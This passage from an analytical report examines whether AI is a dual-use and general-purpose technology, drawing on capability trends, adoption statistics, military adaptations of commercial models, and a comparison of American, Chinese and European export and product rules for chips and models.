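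The closest thing to a large data set on denying rivals dual-use goods covers economic sanctions in general. The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

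Sanctions usually aim to change another government's policy, but an export control can succeed by delaying a rival's weapons or making them worse, even if the rival's policy stays the same. Pape's low count of successful sanctions therefore does not settle whether export controls work. A lack of computers never made the Soviet Union change its policy, but a delay of a few years could still have been worth having.

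The economic costs to the state imposing controls are easier to observe, but they are also hard to attribute. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique from the CoCom era, puts the share of American industrial exports that needed licences at about 40 per cent. Merton cites the American satellite industry, whose share of the world commercial market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. He blames controls introduced in 1999 to keep satellite technology from China, and says they strengthened European competitors. The figures start four years before those controls, so some of the fall may have had other causes. The industry later recovered to about half the market. Merton attributes the recovery to changes in policy on commercial space ventures, not to the export controls.

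## How well AI fits both descriptions

People can copy AI models at almost no cost, as they can encryption software. But encryption does only one job, while people use AI models to write code, sort intelligence reports and answer customer complaints. AI is therefore a stronger candidate than encryption for both labels, dual-use and general-purpose. It meets some criteria more clearly than others, and its scores on the dual-use scales depend on whether one is rating chips, model weights, chatbots or finished applications.

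### Rate of improvement

A general-purpose technology has to keep improving, and AI does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

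The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning a 27-hour horizon into 62 hours or 12. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

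Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's newest tests include tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

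In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam matches the extrapolation to the models the companies were using, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

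The extrapolated figures were converted from a general capability score, not measured by METR, and Naam acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. His evidence is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of dependable office work, but it doesn't show that AI has stopped improving. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew between June and October, though more slowly than forecast.

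### Breadth of use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the wider question, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) reports a rise from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.

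AI use extends well beyond technology companies. It is more common in information and finance, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, but 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses also reported using it in the October survey. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives rates of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 per cent for those with fewer than 50. Under a presidential order, the Bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey question, and this change could disrupt the data series again.

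Other measures of AI adoption are much higher because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of them with the Census Bureau's survey. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey in 97 countries said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. In September 2026, 55.9 per cent of the payments company Ramp's American business customers paid for an AI product. Ramp's figure leaves out free tools and includes subscriptions that nobody uses. Of the three samples, only the Census Bureau's represents American businesses as a whole.

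AI use still takes up little working time. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that it accounted for only 6.3 per cent of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2 per cent of them. Averaged over all workers on a 40-hour week, that is about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved. Regular use is less common. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study in which 28 per cent of American employees said they used AI at least weekly.

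Researchers also estimate how much work AI could affect, which they call *occupational exposure*. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) compared job descriptions with what language models could do. It estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent at least half. Employers may never act on this potential, but it suggests that the low share of working hours reflects how firms have used AI so far more than a shortage of suitable tasks.

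AI is pervasive if that means most sectors use it, but not yet if it means most firms depend on it. Electricity would not have met the second standard in its early decades either.

### Complementary innovation and delay

Some examples of users innovating with AI are easy to find. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in research that used to require months of laboratory work. The theory of general-purpose technologies also predicts that users will need to reorganise before they get the full benefit, and the best evidence of this comes from software.

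*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, using a sample of more than 100,000 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. With agents that work alongside the programmer, the total gain reached 140 per cent, and with agents that work on their own it reached 180 per cent. But the gains shrank at each later stage of production. MIT Sloan reports that developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and issued 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

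Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, since somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose output *Y* depends equally on AI effort *A* and human effort *H*, both of which start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

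*Y* = [(*A*<sup>−3</sup> + *H*<sup>−3</sup>) / 2]<sup>−1/3</sup>

If AI effort doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. To get more, the firm has to change what its people do, much as factory owners had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric motors. The human bottleneck will also shrink if AI takes over more of the checking and releasing, so the figure of 0.25 applies only to the tools and firms of this period.

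Most firms have seen little effect from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. When the Census Bureau asked American firms about employment alone, 95.7 per cent reported no change, as Tabarrok notes.

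This pattern fits a general-purpose technology in its early years, but it would also fit a technology that never pays off. The software study helps distinguish the two because it found large gains in individual tasks and then located where they disappeared. A useless technology would not have produced those gains. However, software is an unusually favourable case, since programmers adopt new tools quickly and computers can test much of their work. Similar findings from hospitals or construction firms would be stronger evidence that AI is developing as the dynamo did.

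### Military use of commercial models

AI is clearly dual-use in the military sense. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, reports that armed forces increasingly adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and control, and targeting. Many military AI systems also run on cloud services developed for ordinary businesses. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell chatbots to the public.

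A case from China shows how few steps it can take to turn a civilian AI model into a military one. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it against someone who had already downloaded the weights.

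The ChatBIT researchers described an experiment, and there is no public evidence that Chinese units relied on ChatBIT. The evidence that armed forces buy and adapt commercial models is generally much stronger than the evidence that the models help them win battles. Operational details are usually secret, and officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate.

### Hacking and biology

Two other abilities matter for the looser sense of dual-use, which is that people can use a technology for good or harm. Hacking is dual-use in both senses, because armies and criminals both attack computer networks, and companies use the same skill to find and fix their own security flaws.

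In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software, because its hacking ability had improved sharply. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. The better-established gain is the more worrying one, because a working exploit is mainly useful to an attacker or to someone testing defences, whereas finding flaws helps defenders as much as attackers.

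The evidence on biology is weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that good written advice does not quickly replace practical skill at the bench, which is a reason not to infer laboratory skill from exam scores. But a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, and it did not test what AI does for trained biologists. The models are also well over a year old, a long time in this field, so the result cannot show that current models make no difference.

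### Chips, weights, chatbots and applications

AI consists of several layers with different physical properties. These layers rate differently on Vaynman and Volpe's two scales, distinguishability and integration. Vaynman and Volpe instead treat AI as one technology and expect it to fall in their "dead zone" for arms control.

| | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How widely used? | What could inspectors check? |
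|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | No, but an observer can count them | Widely, though many are in large data centres | Number and location |
| Model weights | No | Potentially everywhere, since copies cost almost nothing | Very little |
| Hosted chatbots | Rarely from outside, sometimes for the provider | Very widely | The provider's records, which contain customers' secrets |
| Finished applications | Sometimes | Often narrowly | Particular systems, if the owner allows it |

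The same AI chip can be used for drug trials and missile design without modification, so it scores very low on distinguishability. But a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a big building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. An inspector can therefore establish how much computing power a country has in its large data centres without knowing what it is used for.

Model weights have no such physical signs. The file is the same whether a bank or an air force runs it, and the ChatBIT team needed only further training to adapt an existing model for military work. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a file exists, but not that it is the only copy. Letting a rival examine the weights closely would also be close to handing over the model. Of the four layers, weights fit the dead zone best.

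A foreign observer of a hosted chatbot sees only encrypted traffic, but the provider knows who its customers are and may be able to read what they ask. This information helps identify obvious military uses, such as a weapons laboratory asking about warheads, but it is less helpful for a request to plan fuel deliveries to forty sites, which could come from an army or a supermarket. The provider's records also contain many customers' private information, so few governments would show them to a rival's inspectors.

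Finished applications vary most in how well they suit both military and civilian use. Software that connects a camera to a gun is easier to recognise as military than the model inside it, and a program that reads X-rays has little use in combat. A defence ministry and an insurance office can use the same writing assistant. Even some apparently military applications can be adapted for civilian use. Bego gives the example of drone targeting systems, which oil and gas companies could adapt to monitor remote installations.

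The layers score differently because only the start of the chain is bulky and physical. Chips are easy to count, but counting them doesn't show how people intend to use them. That can become visible only near the end of the chain, in applications, which are numerous and easy to change.

### What this means for verifying an agreement

A treaty that banned military AI but permitted civilian AI would have to distinguish the two, which is hardest for weights and chips. A limit on computing power, such as a cap on the number of advanced chips in a country, would avoid that problem because inspectors would only have to count the chips. But the cap would restrict medical research as well as weapons design. It would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

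Nuclear inspections are a partial precedent for AI inspections. Vaynman and Volpe cite an American official who argued in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often locate nuclear plants on their own but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspections. The same is broadly true of large data centres. But unlike a nuclear plant, a single data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army at once, so an inspector who examined the computing work rather than just counting the chips could learn secrets about all of them.

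Past treaties offer some ways to reduce that risk. Chemical companies also use their technology very widely, and during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention they pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. Negotiators could let inspectors into the chip halls of a data centre without giving them access to its software. The inspectors could then verify a limit on the number of chips, but not a promise about how the chips are used.

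For AI applications, rules about behaviour are more practical than limits on possession. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could check the other's command system, so the agreement's value depends on whether each has its own reasons to honour it.

An agreement on open-weight models could at most cover future releases, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. It would also need the support of every country able to produce a good model, or developers elsewhere would supply replacements.

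### Copying and the open-weight gap

Ding and Dafoe gave around the 2050s as an illustrative date for the end of AI's slow early period. Several differences between AI and electricity affect that estimate, some making it earlier and others later.

An army can download an open-weight model, whereas to use electricity it had to buy or build generators, cables and motors. Downloading removes much of the delay in obtaining the technology, but the army still needs chips to run a large model for thousands of users, technicians to connect it to old equipment, and officers who know when to distrust its answers. Ding and Dafoe's theory depends mainly on these slower steps, so easy copying weakens it less than it first appears to.

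Open-weight models are also only months behind closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. By comparison, Russia was about 20 years behind Britain in electricity.

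A few months can still matter when progress is this fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leader has a horizon a little over half as long, and a model six and a half months behind has one less than a third as long. These conversions are rough because Raschka and Epoch AI used different tests from METR's. They also leave out models that companies keep for themselves. A slightly older model is probably good enough for most routine military work, such as translating documents, but it may not be when one side's hackers are up against the other's defenders.

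The short gap supports Horowitz and Drezner's expectation that commercial technology reaches many countries quickly. It also means that a leading domestic AI laboratory matters less for access than Britain's electrical industry once did, as long as developers keep publishing model weights. If they stopped, countries without a laboratory would depend on foreign services that the supplier could cut off.

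### A few leading firms

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, but this concentration has precedent. General Electric, Westinghouse, Siemens and AEG dominated electrical manufacturing by the early twentieth century. Today's leading AI firms have more direct control over how their technology is used. A manufacturer could not switch off a motor it had sold, but the provider of a hosted model can refuse a customer or change the model overnight.

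Concentration may shorten the delay for an army on good terms with these companies, because one contract brings a frontier model to every branch with a suitable network. It also creates a dependency. Bego cites a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic as a sign of the dangers companies face in such close relationships, and the armed forces run a corresponding risk if they build their procedures around one supplier's model. Bego also describes governments paying for domestic alternatives, even if they are more expensive or less mature, to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. This duplicated effort could slow adoption in the short run and spread the necessary skills more widely later.

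### AI that helps build AI

Earlier general-purpose technologies also helped improve themselves. Electric machine tools made better motors, and engineers have long designed computer chips on computers. AI goes further because it can do part of the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

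People who accept the estimate disagree about what follows. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep speeding up, because more research labour helps only if there are enough chips to run the experiments. He thinks the doubling so far rules out the strongest version of that objection, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

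AI could improve faster without spreading faster. Faster improvement could delay some adoption if a defence ministry takes three years to approve a system and finds that its model is by then several generations old, or puts off buying because a better model is always coming. It could also widen the gap between open-weight models and the best models if the leading companies keep their best models for their own research. That would favour the countries where those companies are based.

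The prediction of slow diffusion is even less likely to hold if AI also starts to do the complementary work. Electric motors could not redesign a factory or train an electrician, so electrification had to wait for people who could. An AI system can already write the software that connects it to an old database and teach a clerk how to use it. Armies would then need fewer of the kind of technicians Russia lacked in 1914. They would still need budgets and laws that allow the change, and commanders willing to give up authority, unlike the American naval officers who resisted radio.

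## How governments classify AI today

The United States, China and the European Union each separate security matters from ordinary products at a different layer of AI. American export law concentrates on advanced chips. In October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of the technology behind its most capable models but still letting foreigners use those models online. The European Union regulates AI systems much as it regulates lifts and toys, but its AI law does not apply to purely military systems.

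### American chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS (2023) said that controlling these chips was critical to limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It also said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade.

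The first rule covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing two chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data more slowly. It could sell them legally for about a year. In October 2023 BIS restricted them too by judging chips on calculating performance alone, which also brought a gaming card under the rules.

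The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now scores chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Under the 2023 rule, exporters generally needed a licence to send China a data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more.

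In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to extend these controls to the whole world. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the resulting AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule required licenses worldwide for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies. It also created the first American export control on model weights, which covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations but exempted open-weight models.

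Companies never had to follow the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Exporters were then unsure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied.

American policy on individual chips has also changed abruptly. On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case against a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds.

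In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put the new approach into law by replacing the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

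### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in a third country. Because the chips never entered China, the controls on shipping them there did not apply. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this gap. According to the BIS press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, directed the work and wrote the rule.

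BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo. A company counts as based in one of these places if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

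According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a plausible rate for training, those chips would need over ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The limit is far below what a company would want for training a frontier model, and it also affects companies that only want to run such a model for many users.

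The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work over a network as if they were one. A Chinese company might try to stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work better for answering users' questions, since each provider could run its own copy of the model.

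The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data centre operator that bought chips to serve local customers will need a licence if it later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Operators that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future purchases. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

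The same rule requires a licence for any export of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced designs manufactured elsewhere. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

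### An exemption for recommendations

The licence requirement for data centres with Chinese customers does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop shows a visitor or which videos appear next on a social network. BIS says these programs do not pose the same threat to national security.

Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Japan. Under this rule, the data centre needs a licence if the retailer uses them to train a large language model, but not if it uses them to decide which shoes to show each shopper. The building, the chips and the customer are the same, so the licence requirement has to depend on the kind of calculation.

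The exemption makes sense given BIS's concerns, since a program that ranks shoes for an online retailer is of little use in designing a missile. But it is hard to enforce because, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, these uses have low distinguishability. A data-centre operator can look up who owns a customer, but it may have to examine the customer's software to find out what the customer is calculating, and a retailer has commercial reasons to keep that software secret. A customer could also start with recommendations and later switch to another use.

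Both governments have treated recommender systems as a security matter in other contexts. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, partly out of fear that China could influence what Americans watched. China had added personalised recommendation technology to its export-control catalogue in 2020, which gave Beijing a say in any such sale. The November rule regulates computing power, which has little to do with either concern.

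### Selling American AI abroad

The US government also wants other countries to buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme for complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can help those it selects with loans and diplomacy. The November press release also commits the United States to promoting American technology worldwide for "legitimate commercial purposes".

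The United States promotes chip exports to some countries and restricts them to others, so its classification depends on the buyer as much as the chip. This is consistent if the government is worried about relative gains, and sales to friendly countries also make those countries more dependent on American suppliers.

The two aims conflict in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which the United States treats neither as close allies nor as adversaries. A Brazilian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in São Paulo without one. This difference reduces the risk of diversion if American companies are easier to supervise, and also gives them a commercial advantage. Brazilian officials may see that advantage as the licence requirement's real purpose, and it gives local companies a reason to look for chips from other countries.

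### The order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier, responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans.

Most of the chip rules apply to any product above a certain performance level. This order applied to two products from one company, and it covered the use of a finished model, not the hardware needed to build one.

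Under the American "deemed export" rule, letting a foreign national see controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. It is unclear how this rule applies to a hosted model, because users receive the model's answers, not its weights, and American officials have generally treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export of the software. Export law also does not normally control information that is already public, which includes much of what a chatbot writes in its answers.

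Nationality is also hard for an online service to check. A Canadian living in Chicago signs in the same way as her American neighbour, and a company in Ohio may have engineers from a dozen countries sharing one account. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which suggests it had no quick way to separate American users from foreign ones.

The US Commerce Department soon withdrew the order, according to a 6 July report in *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade digest from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a government office in Shenzhen. US export law has had no separate category for model weights since November, when BIS repealed the one that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

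Even a few weeks' interruption could hurt the export programme. A foreign bank choosing an AI supplier now knows that the US government can cut off its access overnight. That gives it a reason to choose an open-weight model it can run itself, and many of the best of those are Chinese.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, disagreed over whether a company should be able to limit what its own government does with its models. The department wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that its models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human supervision, and that the law had not kept up with what AI made possible in surveillance. The department replied that a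 private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under a different law.

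The Pentagon treats a frontier model as a strategic good that the state must be able to obtain reliably. In less than four months, the US government called Anthropic a risk to military supply chains and judged its models too sensitive for foreigners to use. These positions are compatible, since a supplier can have a powerful product and be unwilling to provide it on the customer's terms. But the Pentagon's label was designed to address hostile foreign influence, and its dispute with Anthropic was about a contract.

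### China's draft export catalogue

China's commerce and science ministries jointly issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

The public could comment until 15 November, and the catalogue still appeared to be a draft in early December. However, the announcement also introduced a registration requirement that took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology, including in deals already under way. They must name the parties and state the destination, intended use and expected value.

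A large language model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang:

- **Training compute.** Its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it.
- **Size.** It has at least two trillion parameters.
- **Ability.** It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft would also restrict exports of models trained on data that China classes as "important", and ban exports of models trained on the more sensitive "core" data. It would restrict exports of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, if they could, for example, reliably choose among 200 or more outside tools, or break a job into at least 20 linked steps with a high rate of success. It would ban exports of high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government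 work.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft also covers designs for AI chips built in stacked layers. China therefore wants to protect some of its hardware knowledge too, although American companies still design the leading chips.

The ministry's reasons cover both senses of "dual-use". *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a spokesperson as saying that some of the technologies could help attack military and government systems, and could endanger everyone if criminals or terrorists obtained them. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, but only restrict exports of AI tools that help both attackers and defenders find software flaws.

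### What China leaves unrestricted

Most foreign users of Chinese AI would notice no difference. 谢 and 黄 report that the controls would not cover access through websites, apps or the connections that let other companies' software use a model, nor would they cover small versions that run on a user's own device. *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, states that products made with the listed technologies are also outside the controls. China would thus treat a chatbot as an ordinary service and the technology behind it as strategic, whereas the American order in June restricted the service itself.

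The controls would apply when a company transfers ownership of restricted technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or installs a restricted model on someone else's servers in another country. They would also apply when a foreign company takes control of a Chinese company that owns the technology.

荣 connects that last provision to Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was over. With registration, officials would learn of such a deal before it was signed and would not have to undo it afterwards.

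The draft is lenient towards open-weight models. Technology that is already public is exempt, and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that companies could get automatic licences for future open releases. 荣 lists three models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The published versions of the first two would be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 would not, because its developer has kept it closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it would be restricted as one of the ten most capable models if its weights were not already public.

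A Chinese company would therefore need permission to install a powerful closed model for one foreign customer, but could expect automatic approval to release a similar open model worldwide. This makes more sense if China mainly wants to spread its models widely while keeping control of its companies and unpublished technology than if it mainly wants to deny rivals the technology, since an American laboratory could download the open model too. Automatic licensing also leaves officials able to withhold licences later.

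### AI as a product in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, follows the structure of product-safety law. It sorts AI systems mainly by the risk of their intended use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or control the safety functions of a lift, must meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Their makers must show that the systems comply and give them the CE mark, which also appears on toasters. For customer-service chatbots, companies mostly have to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

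The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An image-recognition system sold to both farmers and an army has to comply, but a version made only for the army is exempt. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the EU has no common rules for military AI.

The Act sets separate duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The term does not refer to the economists' three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

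The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The European Commission can also put a model in this category for other reasons, including how many people and businesses use it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which go well beyond the usual concerns of product safety. But the duties still take the form of product regulation, because they apply when the developer offers the model in the European market, whatever the nationality of its users.

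Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, much as a safety regulator can withdraw a faulty appliance.

### The regimes side by side

| Layer | What the rules restrict or require | Trigger | Main exemptions |
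|---|---|---|---|
| American rules on chips | Licences for exports and for some data centres abroad | Chip performance, destination, and where the user's parent company is based | Commercial recommender systems; American-owned companies in the five added countries, with reporting |
| American order on models, June 2026 | No use of two named models | User's nationality | Withdrawn by early July |
| Chinese draft on models | Licences to transfer, license or install the technology abroad | Training compute, size, ranking or sensitive data | Public technology; online services; automatic licences for open releases |
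| European rules on AI systems | Safety standards for sale and use in the EU | Risk of the intended use | Exclusively military or national security uses; scientific research |
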